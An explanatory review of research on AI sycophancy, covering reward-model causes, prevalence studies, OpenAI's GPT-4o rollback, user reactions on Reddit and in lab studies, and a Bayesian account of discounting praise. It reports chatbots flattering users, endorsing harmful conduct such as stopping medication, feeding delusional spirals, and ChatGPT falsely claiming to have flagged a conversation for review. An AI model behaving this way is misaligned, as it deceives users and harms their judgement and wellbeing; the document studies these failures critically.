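# How people's trust changes after they learn that an AI was flattering them

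## AI flattery and the ways users find out about it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often praise users' work and side with them in disputes more than the facts justify. Researchers call this sycophancy. Most users have no particular reason to question the praise, but some later learn that the AI would have praised almost anything. They may go on as before, discount the praise but keep using the AI's other answers, stop trusting the AI altogether, or lose faith in their own work. Their reaction may depend on what they believed beforehand and how they found out.

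### Terms

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, affirm or praise users beyond what the facts support. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as a fault only where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. Other researchers use different criteria. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured agreement with factual errors, endorsement of a user's conduct in a quarrel, support for a user's politics, and failure to question how a user had framed a problem. These differences make rates hard to compare across studies.

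Flattery is the part of sycophancy that consists of inflated praise for the user's work, ideas, conduct or character. Users can expose it by submitting the same work twice and changing only what they say about it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini this way with arguments, mathematical work and poems. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive in 94.7% of comparisons when the user claimed to like the work, and in 79.5% when the user claimed to have written it.

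Trust is an attitude: how far a person expects the AI's answers to be accurate and honest. Reliance is behaviour: how far the person uses or follows what the AI says, whatever they report about trust. An experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal Science, shows the two coming apart. The researchers asked 801 people to imagine themselves in a dispute in which outside observers had put them in the wrong, and gave them a reply that either took their side or did not. Some participants heard that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had; in fact an AI had written all of them. Those who believed they were reading an AI trusted the adviser less and thought the advice poorer. But a flattering reply shifted their view of who was right, and their willingness to make amends, about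 as much as it did for everyone else. (The dispute was imaginary, so this is influence on judgement and stated intention, one step short of conduct.)

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on an AI and how reliable it is on the matter at hand. That reliability can vary widely between kinds of question. Naveed and Fain ran their model in four versions, with instructions ranging from putting accuracy first to putting agreement first. All four scored 53% or 54% on neutral exam questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, final accuracy ranged from 81.9% for the accuracy-first version to 8.7% for the most agreeable one. A well-calibrated user of the most agreeable version would trust it about as much as the others on a neutral question, but hardly at all after revealing the answer they hoped to hear.

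### Why training on approval produces flattery

Developers shape an assistant partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If people lean towards answers that agree with them, the reward model picks up the leaning and training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the idealised case, training reweights every possible answer by its score:

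new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training pressure. Agreement with a user's mistake becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average weighting factor than correcting ones. To measure how often reward models favor agreement, the researchers took questions in which the user stated a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the top-scoring answer from larger and larger pools, the model became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

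People's preference for agreeable answers may be weaker than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets of people's choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often widest where the user was right. They also found a cause outside training, as placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. Friendliness also contributes. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models with extra training in warmth had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals when users stated a false belief.

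### How common it is, and how people respond before they notice

In the most thorough comparison with human behaviour, Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and counted only answers that clearly endorsed or declined to endorse the user's actions or plans. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often on average. Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had blamed the writer in every post the researchers used, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In one example reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that having no bins meant visitors should take their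 rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and criticised the park. On 6,560 statements describing harmful conduct, including lies and forged signatures, the models' endorsement rate was 47%.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and isolated about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these. That overall figure understates the rate in conversations about spirituality (38%) and relationships (25%). The rate was also higher when users contested what Claude had told them (18%) than when they did not (9%).

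These numbers are far lower than those in Science, but Cheng and colleagues deliberately included cases where the user was in the wrong, while Anthropic took conversations as they came. In many of those conversations, agreement may have been fair. Anthropic also used a Claude model as the grader, and people checked only a small subset of its verdicts. The company reports that sycophancy in relationship guidance has since halved, from Claude Opus 4.6 to its successor, Opus 4.7.

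People who have not noticed the flattery tend to trust the AI more and to be more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people chatted live with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. Some talked to a sycophantic model and the rest to one that disapproved of their conduct. The first group ended up about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than the second. Across the experiments, sycophantic replies raised trust in the AI's competence by 6–8% and trust in its integrity by 6–9%, and people rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Participants frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

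Because this design included no neutral AI, it is unclear whether people were rewarding flattery or punishing disapproval. Naveed and Fain's results suggest punishment. In their study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions of the model. Trust averaged 4.26 out of 5 for the default version and 3.73 for the accuracy-first version. The two versions instructed to be more agreeable were trusted no more than the default, which was already quite flattering. The researchers could not tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or only its tone. Either way, users put less trust in the version that held up best under pressure, and they would not have found an ordinary assistant's praise unusual.

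### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025 many ChatGPT users noticed its flattery at the same time. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and reports of absurd praise soon followed. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model was enthusiastic about a business idea for excrement on a stick and approved of a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, a process that took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two public statements acknowledging the problem.

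The second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it, and OpenAI chose to launch based on the users' response. A later New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, blamed an earlier cause, a commercial push for higher engagement.

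### Four routes to discovery

Discovery occurs when a user comes to believe that an AI's past praise was systematic and not earned. Users reach this belief by testing the AI themselves, or they learn of the flattery from another person, another AI, a notice from the maker, or the AI's own admission. These routes give users different information.

Some users check for flattery by testing the AI themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes people who submitted deliberately weak ideas to see whether ChatGPT would praise them. If it does, the user learns that it praises weak ideas, but still does not know whether their own serious idea was any good.

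Users can also discover flattery by getting a second opinion on the work itself. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT, and came to believe that he had founded a new branch of mathematics that could break encryption. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report, recounts that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and was reassured each time. He then described his supposed discovery and what had followed to Google's Gemini, which estimated the chance that it was true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". His case is extreme. One psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode, though Brooks's own therapist did not consider him delusional.

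Gemini's verdict depended a good deal on Brooks having started a fresh conversation. When the reporters had Gemini and Claude continue his ChatGPT conversation from the middle, both went along with the fantasy much as ChatGPT had. Other people can also lead a user to discover the flattery without judging the user's work. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a man in New York State who believed he was rescuing a sentient chatbot until he read about Brooks in the newspaper and recognised that his own experience was similar.

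A notice from the maker can inform millions of people at once, as in the GPT-4o episode, but it describes a model's behaviour over a period, so individual users cannot learn from it which of the compliments they received were flattery. It also does not reach everyone. Brooks began his conversation on 6 May, four days after OpenAI's second statement, and knew nothing about the episode.

The AI's own admission is probably the least reliable proof of flattery, though it may feel like the most direct. After Gemini's verdict, Brooks confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it conceded that none of the work was real. It also told him it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript, asked the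 company and learned that ChatGPT had no such ability.

A model's confession or denial is weak evidence of whether it flattered the user, and a fluent confession is no stronger. A model that tends to agree with its user will probably also agree when accused of flattery, whether or not the accusation is fair. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a Llama model confessed to four faults that nobody had trained into it on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%. Models in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) almost always denied sycophancy when researchers described a situation in the abstract and asked how they would behave, but across the behaviours tested, such self-reports barely correlated with what the models did. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which concerned stereotypes about age, the model that most readily named its own bias was also the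 one it influenced most.

### Why discovery differs from suspicion

Many people have a general suspicion that chatbots flatter. Brooks had doubts from the first evening, when he pointed out that he had not finished high school and asked whether he sounded delusional. Such a suspicion mostly affects how people hear the next compliment, and they can still think the compliments they received were deserved. Learning that a chatbot did flatter them also casts doubt on praise they accepted weeks or months ago, and on whatever they have done since because of it. During the GPT-4o episode, Fortune (2025) carried a warning that people might make important life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. By the time Brooks turned to Gemini, he had paid for a subscription, drawn his friends into the project and written to the US National Security Agency. He then had to give up more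 than his belief about mathematics. He told ChatGPT that it had convinced him he was a genius, and that he was "just a fool with dreams and a phone".

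## What users say they do once they notice

Allan Brooks ended up doubting both the chatbot and himself. Other people who notice an AI flattering them change much less, and some welcome the flattery. Most of the evidence about them comes from Reddit posts and participants' remarks in laboratory studies.

### Six reactions

Users describe six broad reactions. The first example below comes from Brooks, and the others come from Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues.

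- No change: the user suspects or recognises the flattery and carries on as before. Brooks had doubts on the first evening but kept working on his theory for about three weeks.
- Knowing acceptance: the user recognises the flattery and likes it, or at least does not mind. One user suggested that ChatGPT had become irritatingly sycophantic because of people like themselves, who want a lot of affirmation.
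- Selective discounting: the user gives less weight to the AI's praise and agreement but still uses its other output. One had learned to scan past the compliments to the point where the content started.
- Blanket distrust: the user's distrust extends to everything the AI says, or to all AI systems. One caught ChatGPT contradicting itself about dental care, cars and current events, and decided that it was built to agree and was no longer reliable on anything.
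- Leaving for another system: one user told an offensive joke to Grok, a rival chatbot, was pleased when it called the joke rude, and switched.
- Loss of confidence in one's own work: one user abandoned a project on learning that ChatGPT's encouragement had been flattery.

An observer could easily confuse some of these reactions. Someone who ignores the compliments may use the AI in the same way as someone who believes them. A person who moves to Grok may seem to have given up on chatbots, but still expects one of them to be honest. Users who lose confidence in their own work are judging themselves, so they can hold any opinion of the AI. People can also have more than one reaction. The user who switched to Grok also described setting up ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, apparently with success.

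### What ChatGPT users on Reddit describe

Noshin and colleagues searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, on 1 January 2026. They collected 3,600 posts from July to December 2025 and 140,416 comments, written by about 54,000 people. They sorted what they read into themes and reworded every post they quoted so that nobody could trace its writer. The period began two months after OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, so many of these users had probably already heard that ChatGPT flattered people.

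Some users recognised the flattery from stock openings such as "Beautiful" and "Perfect", or from praise for questions they knew to be ordinary. Others tested for it. One, who relied heavily on ChatGPT for a startup, gave it weak business logic and bad ideas, and it supported them all. Another posed as an irrational, unstable and hostile person, and ChatGPT accepted the persona without question. Some gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. Others compared ChatGPT's answers with those of its earlier versions, with web searches or with books. Still others reworded a question and found that the answer changed to suit the wording.

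A deliberately flawed proposal is probably the best of these tests, because the user already knows what an honest answer would be. A contradiction is weaker evidence, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question. If a second model gives harsher criticism, the first may have been flattering the user, or the second may just be harsh.

Having noticed the flattery, many users tried to get rid of it. They wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, or asked it to draft such instructions itself. They asked what they were overlooking, and where their prejudices lay. One recommended hiding the answer one hopes for: a person who feels ill after eating a banana should ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, without mentioning the illness or allergies. Others traded tips on grammar, such as giving commands that begin with "Be" in place of descriptions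 that begin with "You are". (Whether such countermeasures work is a separate matter.)

Some users cut back on using AI instead. One stopped talking to it as a companion or asking it for recommendations, and urged others to do the same. This user said they had accepted the flattery out of loneliness and come to value it. Others felt that the available settings made the model less intelligent, and stopped using it for emotional matters.

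Some users defended GPT-4o's flattery. One who claimed to work in mental health described its affirming style as healing for people with depression or trauma. Another compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. Learning that the praise was automatic may matter little to people who value an AI's replies for comfort, but it matters to people who wanted an assessment, because they didn't get one.

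The user who abandoned a project had wanted an assessment of it. ChatGPT's encouragement left them deeply convinced that it would succeed. They lost that confidence when many people came to see the chatbot's people-pleasing as an intentional design. The user quit, felt foolish for having trusted the flattery, lost all motivation and could no longer tell what was real. Nothing in the post suggests that anyone had found a fault in the project itself; the user drew a conclusion about it from what they had learned about ChatGPT. Whether that was an overcorrection depends on what other reasons there were to believe in the project, and the user gives none. A single post also shows only that this reaction occurs, not how often.

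### What the Reddit percentages mean

Noshin and colleagues also estimated how common each theme was. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions against sycophancy, 1.3% trust problems, and 0.26% an inflated view of oneself. Roughly 9.5% expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10% positive ones.

To get these figures, the researchers listed telltale words for most themes and looked for posts and comments that contained them. For feelings, they used an existing dictionary that labels words by emotion. They describe the results as estimates and acknowledge that word lists miss some of the ways people express themselves.

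A bigger difficulty is how they collected the posts they counted. They searched for 73 terms that software had extracted from academic papers. Some of these are specific, such as "flattery" and "sycophantic responses", but others, such as "conversation", "letter", "press" and "political", bring in posts that have nothing to do with flattery. The researchers removed irrelevant material by hand while working out their themes, but they describe the counts as covering the whole dataset.

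The share of users who lost trust after noticing flattery could therefore be much higher than 1.3%. The near tie between positive and negative feelings also doesn't show that users are evenly divided, because counting emotional words can't separate cheerfulness about flattery from cheerfulness about something else. People who noticed the flattery but didn't care also have little reason to post. At most, the figures suggest that people on this forum talk more about adjusting ChatGPT than about losing trust in it, and even that depends on how broad each word list was.

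### What laboratory participants said

Laboratory studies avoid part of this problem because researchers can ask everyone who used the same AI what they thought of it. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either adapted its position to the user's or kept giving both sides, and its tone was either warm and complimentary or neutral. Twenty-six people who used the version that adapted and complimented were sceptical of it in their written comments, nearly half of that group if the four groups were about equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man", whom people tend not to take seriously.

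Agreement was more convincing in a neutral tone than with compliments. One man noticed that the chatbot agreed with him but put this down to the good points he was making, not to its programming. Another thought it fine for an AI to adjust to a user whose arguments were valid. Authenticity ratings, on a seven-point scale, showed the same pattern. The complimentary chatbot scored 3.55 when it adapted to the user and 4.03 when it gave both sides, while the neutral one scored 4.09 when it adapted and 3.71 when it gave both sides. The compliments seem to have made the agreement look insincere. Users who rely on gushing praise to spot sycophancy may therefore miss its less obvious forms.

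Some people recognise flattery and still prefer it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 adults under 30 pairs of scripted replies, one of them manipulative, and interviewed them about each pair. In the flattery scenario, the chatbot gave an extravagant estimate of the user's IQ. Only 17 participants saw this as manipulative, though the paper later reports preferences for 25 who recognised it and doesn't explain the difference. Eight of those 25 preferred the flattering reply. One participant said that it was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Across all eleven kinds of manipulation, participants preferred the manipulative reply in 18% of the cases they had recognised, so they were more forgiving of flattery than of most other kinds.

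Others were angry or alarmed. One participant called the system a "sycophant" and said it should tell people when they ask a bad question. Another at first found it heart-warming when a reply praised a user for stopping their medication, but felt "deceived by the first answer" after reading a more responsible reply to the same message. The danger to the user's health may explain why this reaction was much stronger than most reactions to the IQ estimate.

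The same person can also both approve of flattery and be alarmed by it. One participant enjoyed the IQ estimate without entirely believing it, but admitted that it would have influenced them subtly if nobody had pointed out the manipulation. However, all these participants were judging praise for an imaginary user, and it is easier to call flattery harmless when one has not relied on it.

### Where remarks and behaviour part

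People's remarks about flattery don't reliably predict whether they will notice it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students who were new to machine learning two faulty programs to repair. Each student used one chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and another that corrected them. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, and only seven described a difference related to sycophancy.

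One participant said that agreement from chatbots made them "take things with a grain of salt", and that they would prefer a rude chatbot. The same person did worse with the sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own uninformed questions. The researchers had kept the two chatbots similar in tone, so the cue this participant relied on in daily life was little help. This self-blame resembles the loss of confidence that can follow discovering sycophancy, but here it arose because the participant had not noticed the sycophancy.

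When Bo and colleagues asked about chatbots in everyday life, half of the participants recalled one changing its answers to agree with them. Their responses varied as much as those on Reddit. Some routinely asked chatbots for alternatives or for weaknesses in their ideas. One had rewritten ChatGPT's standing instructions to put honesty before validation, but thought this made no difference. Three tried to use AI less. Two found a friendly tone encouraging. One of the seven who had noticed the sycophancy in the experiment no longer took questions to teaching staff, because ChatGPT could answer them. This participant also expected a chatbot to correct their mistakes.

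An earlier study found people using an AI they said they did not trust. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants guessed, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two. Half of the participants had ordinary ChatGPT, and 47 of those 50 used it and followed it every time. The other half had a version instructed to agree with them, and 29 of those 50 used it and followed it every time.

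Carro told half of each group the correct answers as they went along. Among those who never learned them, 16 people used and followed the agreeing version throughout, but 15 of them said afterwards that its answers were not reliable or accurate. Twelve gave its tendency to agree as the reason. This looks like reliance without trust, but if a chatbot endorses every guess, a participant who consulted it, ignored its answer and kept their own guess would also count as having followed it.

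Carro's participants seldom extended their distrust to all chatbots. Most were willing to keep using language models, and 38% said they would under different conditions, for instance with standard ChatGPT. These people blamed the customised version or the prompt the researcher had given them. Carro had made the chatbot's agreement highly exaggerated, which probably made it easier to dismiss as peculiar to that version. People who discover flattery in the assistant they use every day can't attribute it to a customised version in the same way.

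### Suspecting flattery and carrying on

Transcripts show that two men whose conversations with chatbots became delusional eventually suspected the chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites newspaper reports on the two men, Brooks and Eugene Torres. Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

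Two extreme cases show that a person can suspect flattery, even strongly, without acting on the suspicion. Brooks's case suggests one reason, because he took his doubts to the same chatbot he was doubting. These cases cannot show how ordinary users behave.

### The missing experiment

Reddit posts and interviews can't establish how people's reliance on an AI changes after they learn it was flattering them. In a direct test, researchers would give people real AI praise for their own work, tell them that the AI praises almost everything, and then measure how much they still follow its advice. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that does all three.

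Several studies include part of this design. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written from one of four versions of a model that differed in how sycophantic they were, but the researchers don't report telling participants about this afterwards. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) told participants that the AI's sycophantic stance was part of the experiment and not a real judgement of them, but only after the last survey question. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), interviewers revealed a chatbot's hidden conversational strategies to its users in stages, but the strategies did not involve inflated praise.

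The closest match is an experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In it, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. During the conversation, about half saw labels identifying the chatbot's manipulative tactics, including flattery. Afterwards the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups. On three of the five questions, they fell further among people who had seen no labels, fewer of whom had already known about the manipulation.

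Participants also became less trusting of AI assistants in general. Before the study and again after the reveal, they rated how competent and honest such assistants are, whether assistants act in users' interests, and whether they themselves would follow an assistant's advice without checking it. Almost all of these ratings fell in both groups. But the researchers did not ask these questions between the conversation and the reveal, so either event could have caused the drop. Discovering a secret plan to harm the user is also much more serious than discovering inflated praise. Smith and colleagues asked people whether they intended to act on the advice, but did not observe whether they did.

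The researchers did observe how people who were shown the labels behaved during the conversation. These participants carried on without any resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. More often, they disputed its claims or asked for something more specific or more balanced. However, more than a third of the messages came before the first label appeared, so the 40.5% figure probably overstates how many people ignored what they had learned.

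Until someone directly tests how users react to discovering that an AI flattered them, predictions have to rest on related research into feedback that experimenters later discredit, lies that people uncover, and advisers and machines that prove unreliable.

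## How far a user should revise

The Reddit user who abandoned a project on learning that ChatGPT's encouragement was flattery may have overreacted or decided sensibly, depending on how much the encouragement had been worth as evidence about the project. Bayes' rule is the standard formula in probability theory for revising a belief. As *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) notes in a discussion of language models, the rule would specify how far a belief should move if one knew the starting confidence and exactly how informative the source was. Bayes' rule can serve as a yardstick for people's revisions even if they don't reason this way.

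### A worked example

Under Bayes' rule, evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

If a bad draft would have received the same praise as a good one, the praise leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose that before showing a draft to anyone, a writer thinks it has a 30% chance of being good. Statisticians call this starting belief the prior. An honest reviewer praises 80% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts like this one, 300 are good and 700 are bad, so the reviewer praises 240 good drafts and 70 bad ones. Since 240 of the 310 praised drafts are good, praise should raise the writer's estimate to about 77%.

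Suppose the praise comes from an AI that praises automatically 90% of the time, whatever the quality, and otherwise judges as the honest reviewer does. It praises 294 of the 300 good drafts and 637 of the 700 bad ones, so its praise raises the writer's belief that the draft is good only from 0.30 to 0.32 (294 out of 931). Of these compliments, 900 were automatic and carry no information about the draft. The other 31 were honest judgements, but the writer can't tell which kind they received.

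Criticism from this AI, unlike its praise, is as informative as the honest reviewer's. The AI criticises only when it is judging honestly, and its automatic praise replaces nine-tenths of the criticism of good and bad drafts alike. The honest reviewer criticises 60 good drafts and 630 bad ones, while the AI criticises 6 and 63. The proportion is the same, so in both cases the writer's belief that the draft is good should fall to 0.09.

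The same calculation works for other rates of automatic praise:

| Automatic praise | Belief after praise | Belief after criticism | Share of drafts criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest reviewer) | 0.77 | 0.09 | 69% |
| 25% | 0.53 | 0.09 | 52% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 35% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.09 | 7% |
| 100% | 0.30 | (no criticism) | 0% |

Praise from an AI that praises automatically half the time should raise a writer's confidence in their work only about a quarter as much as praise from an honest reviewer. A user can therefore discount an AI's compliments heavily without showing that it flatters constantly.

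In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) prove a general version of this calculation. A reasoner who doubts a source, but otherwise meets standard conditions for rational updating, will act as if each message came with some probability from the source as described, and otherwise from an alternative. One of their examples, a sender who poses as truthful but always sends the favourable message, matches the flattering AI. In their model, each message also changes the reasoner's estimate of how far to believe the source. Before reading the AI's reply, the writer should give it a 10% chance of being an honest judgement. That chance falls to about 3% if the reply is praise and rises to 100% if it is criticism.

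### What counts as overcorrection

After the praise, a writer who thought the AI was an honest reviewer believed the draft had a 0.77 chance of being good. Once they learn how the AI works, they should lower that estimate to 0.32. They have revised too little if their new estimate is above 0.32, and too much if it is below.

Ending below 0.30 is a clearer mistake than ending at 0.31, because it treats the praise as evidence that the draft is bad. Even if the AI praises everything, the user's belief should only return to the prior of 0.30. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a model by Eric Olsson that allows for "anti-reliable" sources, whose reports are evidence against what they claim. People who overcorrect treat the AI as one of these sources. An AI that praises everything is closer to what *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*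 calls a randomizer, a source equally likely to report a claim whether the claim is true or false, so its praise is not evidence either way.

Blanket distrust is also a mistake in this example. A writer who dismisses everything the AI says about the draft will keep their estimate at 0.30 after criticism that should have lowered it to 0.09.

The standard applies to beliefs, so a decision can change sharply without any overcorrection. A project that is worth a year's work at 0.77 may not be worth it at 0.32, so a person can revise their belief correctly and still quit. The Reddit user overcorrected only if they came to think less of the project than they had before ChatGPT commented on it, and had no other reason to.

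Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, analysed why weak praise can lower people's opinion of someone. They concluded that the compliment itself does no damage, and that people draw an inference from the absence of important evidence. If an AI calls most drafts brilliant but describes this one as neatly formatted, the writer may reasonably think less of it than they did before the AI commented, because of what the AI left out. Learning only that the AI flatters people would not justify that lower opinion.

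### Whether automatic praise ignores quality

The example assumes that the AI gives automatic praise to good and bad drafts alike. If it gave extra praise to weak work, perhaps to console the writer, praise could become a sign that a draft is weak. If it saved its most extravagant compliments for strong work, those compliments would still be some evidence of quality.

In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues came close to testing this. They gave chatbots contributions of varying quality from imaginary users of varying ability, and estimated how much praise each contribution deserved. From the least deserving tenth of cases to the most deserving tenth, deserved praise rose nearly 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12 on their scale, while GPT-5.4's actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The 200-fold figure depends on a curve that the researchers fitted to their own judgements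 of what was excessive. GPT-5.4's praise increased with merit, but only weakly, so a user can still learn a little from how strong a compliment is.

How much a user should discount an AI's praise also depends on the subject. The researchers judged GPT-5.4's praise excessive in 49.6% of its replies about moral reasoning, but in only 2.8% of those about school mathematics and none of those about economics. Across the four models they tested, compliments on a user's insight were excessive much more often than compliments on completing a task. Adding "What do you think?" to a message raised GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise from 7.1% to 15.2%. A user who learns that an AI flatters should therefore put much less trust in its claim that an essay is profound, but hardly change how much they trust it when it says a sum is correct.

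Criticism is fully useful only if the AI isn't offering it to please the user. Naveed and Fain found that AI feedback matched how users said they felt about the work. If a user calls their own draft terrible and the AI agrees, the agreement may be as sycophantic as a compliment. An AI told to be harsh may also criticise good and bad drafts alike, in which case its criticism is no more informative than automatic praise.

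### Inflation that a user can undo

Some inflated feedback is easy to correct. If an AI adds two points to every score out of ten, a user who knows this can subtract them to recover the honest score, except near the top of the scale, where scores bunch together because they can't exceed ten. But if the AI gives every draft an eight, subtracting two makes every score a six, and the user still can't tell a good draft from a bad one.

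Real inflation can come close to the second pattern, as it did in AI reviews of scientific papers. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o review papers submitted to the 2025 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference that scores papers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of how human reviewers had rated them, so it inflated the scores of the weakest papers most. Human reviewers who apparently had help from an AI distinguished weak papers from strong ones better than GPT-4o did. They scored weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unaided reviewers did, and strong papers about the same.

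*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) also found that AI reviewers overrated weak papers and came closer to human scores on strong ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would therefore correct the weak papers too little and the strong ones too much. The gap between AI and human scores also varies by model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B scored papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points above human reviewers on three sets of conference papers, while GPT-5.4 scored about half a point below them on two of the sets. A user who learned to discount Llama's reviews would overcorrect by applying the same discount to GPT-5.4's.

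### When the user does not know how much the AI flatters

The writer in the example knew that the AI praised automatically 90% of the time. Real users have to estimate the rate, often from the same conversation they are trying to interpret, and their opinion of their own work affects the estimate. Suppose two writers each think an AI is equally likely to be an honest reviewer or to praise everything. One gives their draft a 30% chance of being good, and the other gives theirs a 90% chance. After one compliment, the first should put the chance that the AI is honest at 24% and the second at 42%, because the second has more reason to expect praise from an honest reviewer. Noor and Yang show that their model produces a form of confirmation bias in this way, without any error in reasoning.

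Chandra and colleagues simulated what happens over a whole conversation. Their model concerns a claim that is either true or false, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
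3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Users started out undecided. The researchers raised the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point.

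The first case is a naive user, who assumes that every reply is impartial. For this user, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so a surplus of twelve misleading reports is enough to produce false certainty. False certainty almost never occurred with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it occurred in half of all conversations when every reply was. A user who gets only sycophantic replies receives no information about the world and becomes certain of whichever opinion they happened to voice first. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm at every setting, so some of the harm comes from the feedback loop between the user's statements and the chatbot's answers.

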